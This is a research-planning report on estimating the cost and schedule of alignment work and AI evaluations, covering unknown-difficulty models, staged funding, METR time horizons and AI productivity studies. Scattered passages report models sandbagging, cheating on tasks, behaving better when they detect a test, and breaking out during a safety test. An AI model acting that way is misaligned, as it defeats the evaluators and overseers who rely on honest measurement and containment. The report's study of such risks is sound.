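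The forecast also changes when the work fails. After 100 researcher-years without success, D must be above 100, and the chance that the next 100 will be enough is log 2 ÷ log(100,000 ÷ 100), or 10%.

| Researcher-years spent without success | Chance that the same amount again will succeed | New P50 for the total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 3,160 |
| 1,000 | 15% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 30% | 31,600 |

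A team that has spent its original P50 of 1,000 researcher-years should therefore expect to need about another 9,000. The estimate can grow this much even if the team has worked well. The first estimate was low because the problem might have been easy, and the team has now ruled that out.

### Testing the assumption

Cotton-Barratt meant the model for cases where no tenfold range of difficulty has more than about a 30% chance of being right. The example meets this condition, since each tenfold range has a 25% chance. But the ceiling is still a judgment call, and it affects some results much more than others. Raising it from 100,000 to 1 million researcher-years lowers the chance of success in the second hundred researcher-years from 10% to 7.5%, but raises the mean eightfold, to about 87,000. The model is therefore reasonable for judging whether to fund the next 100 researcher-years, but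 poor for estimating the average cost.

The rising chances in the table also come from the ceiling, because a team that has spent 10,000 researcher-years has only one tenfold range left below it. For someone who knows almost nothing about the difficulty, Cotton-Barratt suggests a Pareto distribution, which has no ceiling. Each doubling of the total effort then has the same chance of success, however much the team has already spent. If that chance is 50% or less, the mean effort required is infinite.

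Both versions assume that the problem has a solution. If there is a 20% chance that it has none, the P50 in the example rises from 1,000 to 3,160 researcher-years, and the P80 is the full 100,000. If the chance is higher than 20%, there is no P80. After 10,000 researcher-years of failure, an initial 20% chance that the problem is impossible would rise to 50%.

Some work doesn't fit the model. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives the example of clearing a pile of rubbish, where the cost grows with the amount. Reading the records of AI systems' test runs is more like clearing rubbish than searching for a proof. A project can also combine a part whose cost is unknown with a large, predictable part, and Cotton-Barratt notes that its total cost will then cluster just above the cost of the predictable part.

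There is little evidence that real problems follow either distribution. A reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked whether any set of solved problems had followed a Pareto distribution, and whether all-or-nothing success was realistic. Cotton-Barratt calls his models a starting point for people who have nothing better.

If alignment as a whole has taken 10,000 person-years so far and will take at most rocketry's 3.5 million, the even spread implies a 12% chance of success within the next 10,000. The P50 for the total is about 187,000 person-years, well above the 50,000 to 100,000 implied by the guess that alignment is 10% to 20% done. The estimates differ because the model does not account for partial progress.

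### Testing the doubtful part first

A research team can often avoid spending its whole budget on an approach that won't work. Many researchers start with the parts they know how to do. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, used to do this, and often had to throw the easy parts away when the hard part turned out to be impossible. Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, recommends ordering the parts of a project by how quickly they would reveal a failure. If a part takes time t and succeeds with probability p, its failure rate is

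ln(1 ÷ p) ÷ t,

and the part with the highest rate goes first.

Suppose a funder wants the example suite only if it can also detect a model that deliberately underperforms. Building the suite takes 12 months, costs $1.44 million and has a 90% chance of success. Testing a detection method takes one researcher three months and costs $87,500, and the method has a 40% chance of working. (These probabilities are illustrative.) The failure rate is 0.009 a month for the suite and 0.31 for the detection method, so the detection test comes first.

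| Order | Expected time | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Suite, then detector | 12 + 0.9 × 3 = 14.7 months | $1.52 million |
| Detector, then suite | 3 + 0.4 × 12 = 7.8 months | $0.66 million |

Either way, there is a 36% chance that both parts succeed. Starting with the detector cuts the expected cost by more than half, because the team usually learns that the project has failed before it builds the suite.

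The best order is less clear when the uncertain task is also the slow one. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard one takes four hours and has a 40% chance. If failure shows only at the end of a task, the easy one should go first, because skipping the hard task when the easy one fails saves 24 minutes on average, compared with 18 for the reverse order. If failure can show at any moment, the hard task should go first, because it has a slightly higher failure rate per minute.

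Steinhardt would go further and run a quick check on every part before finishing any of them. A team that needs a large data set can inspect a few thousand examples before preparing the rest. For alignment, Hubinger recommends "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to be misaligned. A detector that can't find the misalignment in these models is unlikely to find misalignment that arises naturally.

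The method's weak point is estimating p, the probability that a task succeeds. Steinhardt says he made up the numbers in his examples, and he sorts real tasks into rough groups. His evidence that the method works is his own output, which went from little progress in over a year to a finished project every four months on average, though he also credits other changes.

A failed test can also be hard to interpret. Steinhardt warns that a failed experiment may have tried only 0.1% of the ways to carry out an idea. Wu (2026) models this uncertainty mathematically in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, where an approach can be sound or flawed and a problem easy or hard. Flawed approaches never succeed, and sound ones succeed more slowly on hard problems, so a failure may mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard.

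Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and the problem has a 50% chance of being hard. A sound approach succeeds at a rate of once a year on an easy problem and once in ten years on a hard one. If a team works on one approach for two years and fails, the chance that it was sound falls from 50% to 32%. If the team then spends two years on another approach and fails again, the chance that the first approach was sound rises to 36%, because the problem now seems more likely to be hard, which makes the first failure weaker evidence against that approach.

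Wu proves that the best strategy in this model alternates between new approaches and ones the team had dropped. If the team knew how hard the problem was, it would never return to a dropped approach. Anyone who budgets no money for returning to old approaches is therefore assuming that the difficulty is known.

### Paying in stages

Economists at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, faced a similar problem with new weapons in the 1950s. Marshall and Meckling (1962), in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, compared the earliest and latest available estimates of what 22 aircraft and missiles would cost to produce. After two different adjustments for inflation and changes in the number ordered, the average ratios were:

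| Type | Number | Latest estimate ÷ earliest |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo and tanker aircraft | 4 | 1.2 |
| Fighters | 9 | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| Bombers | 3 | 2.7 to 3.4 |
| Missiles | 6 | 4.1 to 6.4 |
| All | 22 | 2.4 to 3.2 |

The types with the most new technology had the largest errors. A standard correction wouldn't have solved the problem, because the six missiles' ratios ranged from 1.1 to 14.7 under one of the adjustments. Marshall and Meckling believed that most of the error came from design changes, and that estimators could price a fixed design fairly well.

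These were production costs, so they are only indirect evidence about research costs. Marshall and Meckling left out basic research, but they did not think it was any more certain. Air Force contractors also had a reason to bid low, since their contracts usually covered whatever they spent. The data were messy, and some programmes had not finished.

RAND researchers Klein and Meckling (1958) argued in *Application of Operations Research to Development Decisions* that planners should delay commitment by starting with a course of action that suits many possible products and narrowing the choice as development proceeds. A funder of alignment research can do this by paying for one stage at a time and agreeing in advance on the result that would justify funding the next.

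For the detector, the rule might be that it must identify 80% of the models that another team has secretly trained to underperform, while wrongly flagging at most 5% of normal ones, within three months and for no more than $87,500. These thresholds are illustrative, but a rule needs to be this specific. Marshall and Meckling complained that claims of "technical feasibility" were impossible to refute unless they came with a cost and a date, and a grant report's claim of "promising progress" has the same fault.

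Suppose the funder receives ten such proposals, each for a different detector and suite. Ten first stages cost $875,000. On average, four detectors pass, and building their suites costs $5.8 million. The expected total is $6.6 million, compared with $15.3 million if the funder paid for everything at the start. If the detectors succeed or fail independently, there is an 83% chance that no more than five will pass, so $8.1 million is roughly a P80 budget (ignoring overruns on the suites), although no single project has an 80% chance of success.

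Cotton-Barratt's model can supply a stopping rule for a longer programme. After z researcher-years without success, the chance that one more will succeed is about

1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ z)).

With a ceiling of 100,000 researcher-years, the chance that the next researcher-year solves a still-unsolved problem is 0.14% after 100 researcher-years and 0.02% after 1,000. A funder who values a solution at $1 billion and pays $350,000 per researcher-year needs that chance to be at least 0.035%, so they should stop after about 550 researcher-years if the problem is still unsolved. At the outset, the programme has a 44% chance of succeeding by then. The funder should count only the value of having the solution sooner because, as Cotton-Barratt points out, somebody will probably solve a solvable problem eventually.

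Stopping rules affect how researchers behave. In Wu's model of an investor and an entrepreneur, the entrepreneur spends too long on each approach and tries too few. The investor can counter this by offering a larger share of the reward for early success, though growing pessimism about the difficulty can justify raising the share later instead. Under the best contract, the investor sometimes tolerates or even rewards early failure. Alignment grants rarely have a reward to share, but a funder could get some of the same effect by promising new money to teams that quickly show that their idea doesn't work.

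### What money can speed up

A forecast in researcher-years doesn't give a date. Suppose there are five approaches to a problem, and each has a 30% chance of success and needs five researchers for two years. A funder can pay for all five at once, or try them in turn and stop at the first success.

| Plan | Average time | Average cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 2 years | $17.5 million | 83% |
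| One after another | 5.5 years | $9.7 million | 83% |

Running them in parallel costs 80% more and saves three and a half years. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), another RAND study, found the case for parallel work clearest when the advance sought is large, when nobody knows which approach is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Alignment research meets the first two conditions. It meets the third when an approach can be tested on a small model, but not when the test needs a new frontier model.

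The 83% figure depends on the approaches failing independently. If the problem is equally likely to be easy, with each approach having a 50% chance, or hard, with each having 10%, each approach's average chance is still 30%. But the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 69%, because funding five teams does not remove the risk that the whole problem is hard.

Other work has to happen in order, because many experiments depend on earlier results and some problems appear only in systems that nobody has built yet. Model organisms can let researchers do some of that work earlier. Hubinger thinks researchers can probably already use them to study the effects of training on long-term goals, before the problem arises in ordinary models.

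The longest chain of dependent steps sets a minimum for the schedule. If a programme's experiments must be done in sequence and take eight years, the programme will take at least eight years, however many researchers it employs. Money can shorten the chain only by speeding up the steps, for example by paying for more computing power.

This is a reason to start the slow chains early, even when the budget is small. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) also favours earlier work, other things being equal, because nobody knows when the danger will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably be working on the problem later.

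### Counting research effort

All of these calculations treat every researcher-year as equal. That works for estimating salary costs, but a year from a leading scientist may achieve far more than a year from a beginner, and a year spent on the wrong question may achieve nothing. Even counting the years is difficult. *How hard a problem is alignment* used AI models to estimate how much safety work has been done so far. The models started from much the same data, but the lowest estimate was 3,500 to 7,900 person-years and the highest was 12,000 to 26,000.

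A quality-adjusted research year, or QARY, is meant to correct for these differences. It multiplies the time worked by weights for the type of researcher, their ability and the relevance of their topic. Suppose one scientist and four engineers work for a year on a topic with a relevance of 10. If an engineer counts as a tenth of a scientist, the team produces (1 + 4 × 0.1) × 10, or 14 QARYs. If an engineer counts as half a scientist, the same five researcher-years produce 30 QARYs.

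QARYs can help a funder compare programmes, because using them requires people to write down why they prefer one to another. They are much less useful for forecasting the cost of a solution. The relevance weight requires a judgement about which research will turn out to matter, and that is most of what is unknown. An estimator would also need to know how many QARYs the problem will take, and no finished project provides that figure. The total also leaves out computing power and policy work.

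A survey could make the weights depend less on one person's judgment. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research for importance and tractability, and multiplied the two ratings to rank the areas by promise. The ranking can help a funder decide where to start, but an area with twice the score doesn't necessarily need half the work.

### Milestones without a finishing point

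Cotton-Barratt's model assumes that the problem is solved at a definite point, and alignment may not have one. If safety consists of layers of precautions, as *How hard a problem is alignment* suggests it will, work stops when the result is safe enough, and that threshold depends on what the systems can do. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If so, researchers could make steady progress and still have as much left to do as before.

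A precise definition of solving alignment only partly helps in forecasting the cost. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem* requires, among other things, that people can get a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligence from some superintelligent AI systems. That describes an end point, but people would have to agree on what portion is significant, and nobody can test whether the requirement is met until such systems exist.

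The usual reply is that researchers can forecast milestones even if they can't forecast a solution. Leike lists several areas where researchers can already measure progress. They test methods that let weaker supervisors train stronger models by measuring how much of the gap between weak and ideal supervision each method closes. They assess a finished model by having an AI agent try to provoke bad behaviour and another model judge the results. A team can set a target on such a measure, estimate the work needed, and record how far off the estimate was. Anthropic did something similar with its automated search for jailbreaks, which it finished 87 days early.

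A funder could then ask for a P50 and a P80 for each milestone in the next year or two. For anything later, it could ask only for the chance of success with a given budget. Adding up the milestone estimates would not give the cost of alignment, because the list of milestones may be incomplete. Cotton-Barratt also warns that one part of a question can account for almost all of the difficulty, so a team might reach nine of ten milestones and still have most of the work to do.

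Measures can fail as well. Leike expects that once people can no longer understand what a system is doing, improving its score will be like optimising for a test they can't inspect and don't fully trust. Even today, some milestones are hard to schedule. For much of 2025, Leike's team studied how to supervise AI systems, focusing on difficult tasks with no clear right answer. It made little progress, and he writes that the team doesn't really know why.

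## What happens to a schedule when AI systems improve while the work is under way?

The example suite takes 12 months to build, and AI systems will keep improving meanwhile. Tasks designed to challenge today's best model may be too easy for the models on sale when the suite is finished. The team therefore has to forecast how good those models will be, as well as how long its work will take.

### Aiming at future systems

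If time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, a team can estimate how hard its tasks must be:

longest task needed = current time horizon × 2^((build time + useful life) ÷ doubling time).

Turning the formula round gives the date when models will outgrow a suite:

time until outgrown = doubling time × log₂(longest task ÷ current time horizon).

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours, and the funder wants 12 months of use after the 12-month build. In Kwa and colleagues' original trend, horizons doubled about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a more recent doubling time of about four months for METR's chart.

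| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon when the build ends | 128 hours | 52 hours |
| Longest task needed | about 1,020 hours | about 170 hours |
| One baseline at $50 an hour | $51,000 | $8,600 |
| Models outgrow the 80-hour tasks after | 9.3 months | 16.3 months |

At the faster rate, models outgrow the example suite almost three months before the team delivers it, while at the slower rate the suite is useful for about four months. If the team added ten tasks of 1,020 hours each, with two baselines per task, the baselines alone would cost about $1 million, as much as the original estimate for the whole suite.

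These lengths are minimums. The formula gives the task length at which models fail half the time, but a test also needs tasks that they usually fail. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, puts the best horizon at 16 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the same model's horizon at 4 hours if it has to succeed 80% of the time. On the S-shaped curve that METR fits to success rates, those two figures imply that the model would complete 10% of tasks lasting 144 hours. A suite meant to find the limits of that one model would already need tasks longer than any in the example suite.

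### How far to trust the inputs

The starting figure of 16 hours is at the edge of what METR can measure. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find a model's limits, METR needs tasks that the model can't do, and the best models had begun to solve some of the hardest ones. Lee reports that METR's uncertainty range for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, models would take 16 months to progress from 5-hour tasks to 80-hour tasks, but only about one month to progress from 66-hour tasks.

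The figure is probably also out of date. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can now do 30- to 40-hour tasks. If so, models improving at the faster rate would be able to do the 80-hour tasks in only four to six months.

The doubling time looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the formula magnifies small errors in the doubling time. The longest task needed is about 700 hours if the true doubling time is 10% longer than four months, and about 1,600 hours if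 it is 10% shorter.

The choice of tasks matters more. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty (METR, 2026). With a doubling time of 109 days, the formula requires tasks of about 1,700 hours, and with 89 days it requires tasks of about 4,700 hours.

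Using a constant doubling time also means assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. That supports the formula for tasks of a few hours or more, but models may have progressed quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range, which would make the earlier trend look too fast. Nobody has comparable data on tasks of 1,000 hours.

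The pace of AI improvement can also change during a build. In November 2026 METR reported on an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic's models had been improving on the company's capability index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (uncertainty range 1.5 to 2.8). Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up with competitors, and the index doesn't measure time horizons. But if horizons double every seven months during the build and 1.9 times as fast afterwards, the longest task needed rises from 170 hours to 500.

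The rate of improvement also depends on the subject being evaluated. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models on the tasks. A suite of biology or policy tasks might remain useful for longer, so METR's doubling time may not apply to it.

### How long evaluations have lasted

METR released its enlarged suite on 29 January 2026 because most tasks in the original had taken people 8 hours or less. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the new suite as "now nearly saturated". As a suite nears saturation, the results depend more on the method of calculation. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less.

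*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) contained METR's next update, on 20 November. Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The original suite dates from March 2025, so METR has needed new tasks about every ten months, which is less time than the example suite takes to build.

Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, in July 2025 and declared it saturated about 14 months later, in September 2026.

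Progress can also spoil an evaluation without making its tasks too easy. METR ran a randomised trial comparing how fast programmers worked with and without AI. In the follow-up, some programmers refused to take part, or withheld work, because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to do it without AI. Others were running several AI agents at once, so the time spent on any one task was no longer a good measure of how fast they worked. A bigger set of tasks would not have fixed these problems, and METR now considers this method unreliable.

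### When the budget doesn't cover the hardest tasks

Long tasks also cost more to run. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, found in METR's data that doubling the time a task takes a human typically doubled the cost of having a model attempt it. Bova then simulated what happens if evaluators can't afford the full range of tasks.

The simulation covers 2025 to 2030 in steps of three months. At each step, the program predicts the best model's ability from the seven-month trend and assembles an evaluation for it. A full evaluation runs from tasks that the model should complete 90% of the time to tasks that it should complete 10% of the time, with equal numbers of tasks for each doubling of length. If the money runs short, the evaluator drops the hardest tasks first. With run costs proportional to task length, Bova's cost formula reduces to

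longest affordable task = shortest task + share of budget × (longest task − shortest task).

Take a model with a 16-hour horizon and the success curve described earlier. The full range for it runs from 1.8 to 144 hours.

| Share of full budget | Longest task | Tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 144 hours | 100% |
| 50% | 73 hours | 85% |
| 10% | 16 hours | 50% |

Halving the budget harms the evaluation little, because the few longest tasks account for so much of the cost. With a tenth of the budget, the evaluator can still run half of the tasks, but none that the model would usually fail.

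Bova compared two ways of using the results to decide whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, set at 2²⁰ seconds (about 291 hours) of human work. The first fits a curve to the successes and failures and reads off the time horizon, as METR does. It detected the crossing at about the right time even on a small budget. The second, which Bova considers closer to usual practice, adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty, weighting harder levels more, and compares the total with a fixed pass mark. It worked well only with nearly the full budget, and with less it detected the crossing late or, often, not at all.

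Suppose the 8-, 16-, 40- and 80-hour tasks in the example suite are worth up to 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and the developer has promised to act when a model scores 7 out of 10. If the team doesn't have the resources to run the 80-hour tasks, the maximum score is 6, so no model can reach the threshold, however dangerous it is.

The simulation probably overstates how well curve-fitting works, because Bova generated the models' successes from the same kind of curve that this method fits. He also gave every model's curve the same steepness, although steepness varies a lot among real models. In practice, curve-fitting can give imprecise estimates when a model solves the hardest tasks, as Opus 4.6's range of 5 to 66 hours shows. More importantly for a schedule, the simulated evaluator always has suitable tasks ready and needs only the money to run them. The simulation leaves out the cost of staff and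 the time for research and testing, which Bova suggests adding. Real evaluators who had to spend a year building each new set of tasks would detect some thresholds later than his results suggest, whichever method they used.

### Less time with each model

Even a suite that is hard enough has to fit into the time a developer allows for testing. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a new model before its release. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon. Its staff set up access, use a small set of practice tasks to choose agent software, and start six runs of each task in the main set. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but often the software breaks or tasks need fixing. Several people then check suspicious runs.

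Testers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much each can use. The example suite needs 400 attempts for one system. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. As an illustration, if the agent works at three times human speed and the developer's cap allows ten attempts at a time, the average attempt takes 12 hours and the full set takes 20 days. A five-day window leaves room for 100 attempts, which is enough for one per task in each setting with a few left over.

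At the same speed, a single attempt at a 1,020-hour task would take 14 days. More connections wouldn't shorten it, so a suite hard enough for future models might not fit in a pre-release window.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get short windows and limited access because developers let them in voluntarily. Testers have to stay on good terms with the developers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should happen during training, since a misaligned model could already do harm at that stage. This would make the work depend less on the release date, but a team would have to pay for more rounds of testing. Testers would also need secure computers from the start. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test in July 2026, and Chan doubts that anyone can reliably contain a system much smarter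 than its makers.

Models also cheat, and checking for this takes longer when there are more attempts. If a program flags 40 of the 400 attempts and two reviewers each spend an hour on every flagged one, the checks take both reviewers a full working week, which is as long as the five-day window.

A harder problem arises when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. METR says AI systems can usually tell when they are being tested, and behave better as a result. It is considering highly realistic simulations but doesn't know whether they are feasible. It is also looking at ways to detect when a model is thinking about being tested, from its written reasoning or its internal workings. A team can set aside a month to try these methods, but can't be sure that any of them will work. Models might also deliberately underperform on tests of ability. A test suite could then still seem hard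 enough after models had become too capable for it, and the team would order new tasks too late.

### Keeping an evaluation useful for longer

A suite that is built faster doesn't need to be as hard, because AI systems improve less before it is ready. At the four-month doubling rate, cutting the build from 12 months to six reduces the longest task needed from 1,020 hours to about 360, and the cost of one baseline from $51,000 to $18,000.

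The baselines themselves limit how fast a team can build. Suppose everything except the longest baseline takes six months, and one person works on that baseline for 160 hours a month. If the suite is to last 12 months, the length of the task in hours, L, must satisfy

L = 16 × 2^((6 + L ÷ 160 + 12) ÷ 4).

If the rest of the work takes six months, no task length L gives the evaluation its intended useful life, because a longer task takes longer to baseline and that delay makes an even longer task necessary. If the rest of the work takes four months, tasks of about 390 hours are long enough, and the total build takes 6.4 months. A team that can't work that fast has to accept a shorter useful life or estimate human completion times instead of measuring them.

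The team could also build harder tasks at the start and hold them in reserve. Ten 320-hour tasks would extend the example suite's life, counted from the start of the build, from 9.3 months to 17.3 at the faster rate. They would cost $80,000 in staff time and $320,000 in baselines at the suite's usual rates. The team could put off the baselines until models began to solve the 80-hour tasks, and save the money if progress slowed. Timing people on the new tasks would then take about two months if they worked full time and in parallel. Keeping the reserve private also guards against developers training on it. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, suspects such training when every model scores 95%.

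Rolling additions spread the work out, but the cost of each addition grows. To keep up with four-month doubling, the team would have to add tasks of 160, 320 and 640 hours within a year. With ten of each and two baselines per task, the baselines would cost

$160,000 + $320,000 + $640,000 = $1.12 million.

At the slower rate, the team would need fewer than two additions a year. Either way, it should decide in advance how it will choose tasks. METR's trend shifted when it changed its tasks, which it blames on the lack of a rigid selection rule. Without such a rule, it is hard to tell whether progress has sped up or the mix of tasks has changed.

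Marcus points to a cheaper remedy, which is to require more reliable success on the same tasks. If the 80% horizon is now 4 hours, models will need 17.3 months to complete the 80-hour tasks 80% of the time, eight months longer than they will need to complete them 50% of the time. But METR says that measuring 99% reliability would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Requiring higher reliability is also the wrong test for some dangers, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may not need a model that succeeds every time.

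Some measures have no fixed top score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a human would achieve the same improvement for the same money. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, according to a very uncertain estimate based on two contributors' recollections and an AI model's guesses. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the best model gained about 1.5% in speed. A better model could score higher without METR writing a new task. But each result covers a single project, and someone has to check whether small gains are real. METR found that two of the models' apparent gains were random noise.

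Open-ended tasks also leave more room for models to improve, but people have to score them. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. However, Newsroom America reports that the newest models are "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so these tasks may not stay hard enough for much longer than the others.

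Developers can also measure AI's success on their own staff's work, which keeps supplying new tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March, and 46% in October. Naam calculates that, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, the length of task AI can do with 80% success is 33 times shorter on this work than benchmark trends imply. Part of the gap may be because staff who know a project work faster than METR's baseliners, so the same job counts as a shorter task. If a similar gap held at 50% success, AI would need more than two years to reach that rate on 80-hour tasks of this kind, even if the length of task it can do doubled every four months. An outside evaluator can't easily use such a measure, because the tasks are confidential and change from month to month as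 staff learn what to give the agents.

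## How much do AI assistants change the cost and the time?

Progress in AI can make an evaluation too easy, but also cheaper to build. AI assistants speed up much of the programming, but they do little to reduce the cost or time of collecting human baselines, running laboratory sessions or getting access to models. Most of the evidence on how much they save comes from ordinary software projects, and programmers have been poor at estimating the savings.

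### Expected and measured savings

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports METR's original randomised trial. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real jobs, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly assigned each job to allow or forbid its use.

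The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Jobs actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. For a job that takes 100 hours without AI, they would have forecast 76 hours with it, and the job would have taken 119. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

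The trial covered tools from early 2025 and people who already knew large, mature projects very well. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial, AI cut the time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown. For the 47 recruits, the estimated saving was 4%, with an interval from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown.

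METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger, because programmers' reluctance to work without AI distorted this trial. Between 30% and 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. AI therefore probably saved programmers time by early 2026, but the trial is very weak evidence of how much.

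### From code to finished product

Writing code is only one stage of making software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 programmers who adopted AI tools with similar programmers a year earlier. Using all the types of tool studied increased commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50%, and the number of software releases by 30%. Agents that work alongside a programmer increased lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%.

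Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes for each other, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both have equal weight (an illustrative assumption), then

output = (½ × c^(−3) + ½ × h^(−3))^(−1/3),

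where c is the amount of code coming in and h is the human effort at that stage, both equal to 1 before AI. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%, unless people also put in more effort.

More releases may not mean more useful software, either. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* notes that the number of new apps in popular app stores grew without a matching rise in downloads or reviews. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them.

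A study of a single company found larger gains. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a target in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. The researchers measured output in pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer submits for others to review. The average rose from 21.2 to 44.3 per active developer per month. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The gain was about 12% when a developer first used AI and reached 100% only after nine months. It was much larger in newer code (44%) than in code from before 2022 (12%, not statistically significant). The company did not limit spending on its commercial AI tools, so the researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry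 average.

Each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The company didn't undo a larger share of its changes, but that measure would miss faults that take longer to appear. Such faults are a particular risk for evaluations, where broken tasks are hard to spot early.

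The evidence is mixed on whether people review AI research code less often when AI helped write it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 public code repositories from AI developers and other organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor.

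Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers a larger gain from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output if each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. The gap between lines of code and releases in Demirer and colleagues' data is a good reason to doubt that each line is still worth as much.

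### Evaluations built by AI

An AI system can now build some kinds of safety test cheaply. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produced 4,000 test items in 7.57 days for $1.34 in fees. Each item pairs an image with a question to test whether a model gives a harmful answer.

The $1.34 covered only the language model that directed the work. The system also ran on 16 graphics processors, which would add about $2,900 if all 16 ran the whole time at an illustrative $1 an hour each. The $1.34 also excludes the pay of the researchers who designed the system and what other people paid to make the existing safety data sets, which supplied 134,000 of the roughly 300,000 images it started from.

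The researchers checked only 150 questions by hand. They found that 140 combined image and text in the intended way, but this doesn't show whether the questions measure a realistic danger. The system gave most weight to items on which existing models disagreed, which helps to rank models but doesn't show how safe a model needs to be. The test also needed no human baselines, unlike the long tasks in the example suite. AI has done less well at designing more open-ended evaluations, as METR's November update showed.

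AI does better at auditing when it can easily tell whether it has succeeded, as in Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks. Finding faulty tasks requires more judgement, and in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, AI agents found about a fifth fewer of them than engineers did. A team could use agents for the first review, but it should still budget for people to check a sample of the tasks the agents didn't flag.

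### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has published costs for an experiment in which AI agents did alignment research. The agents had to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker one as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days on existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

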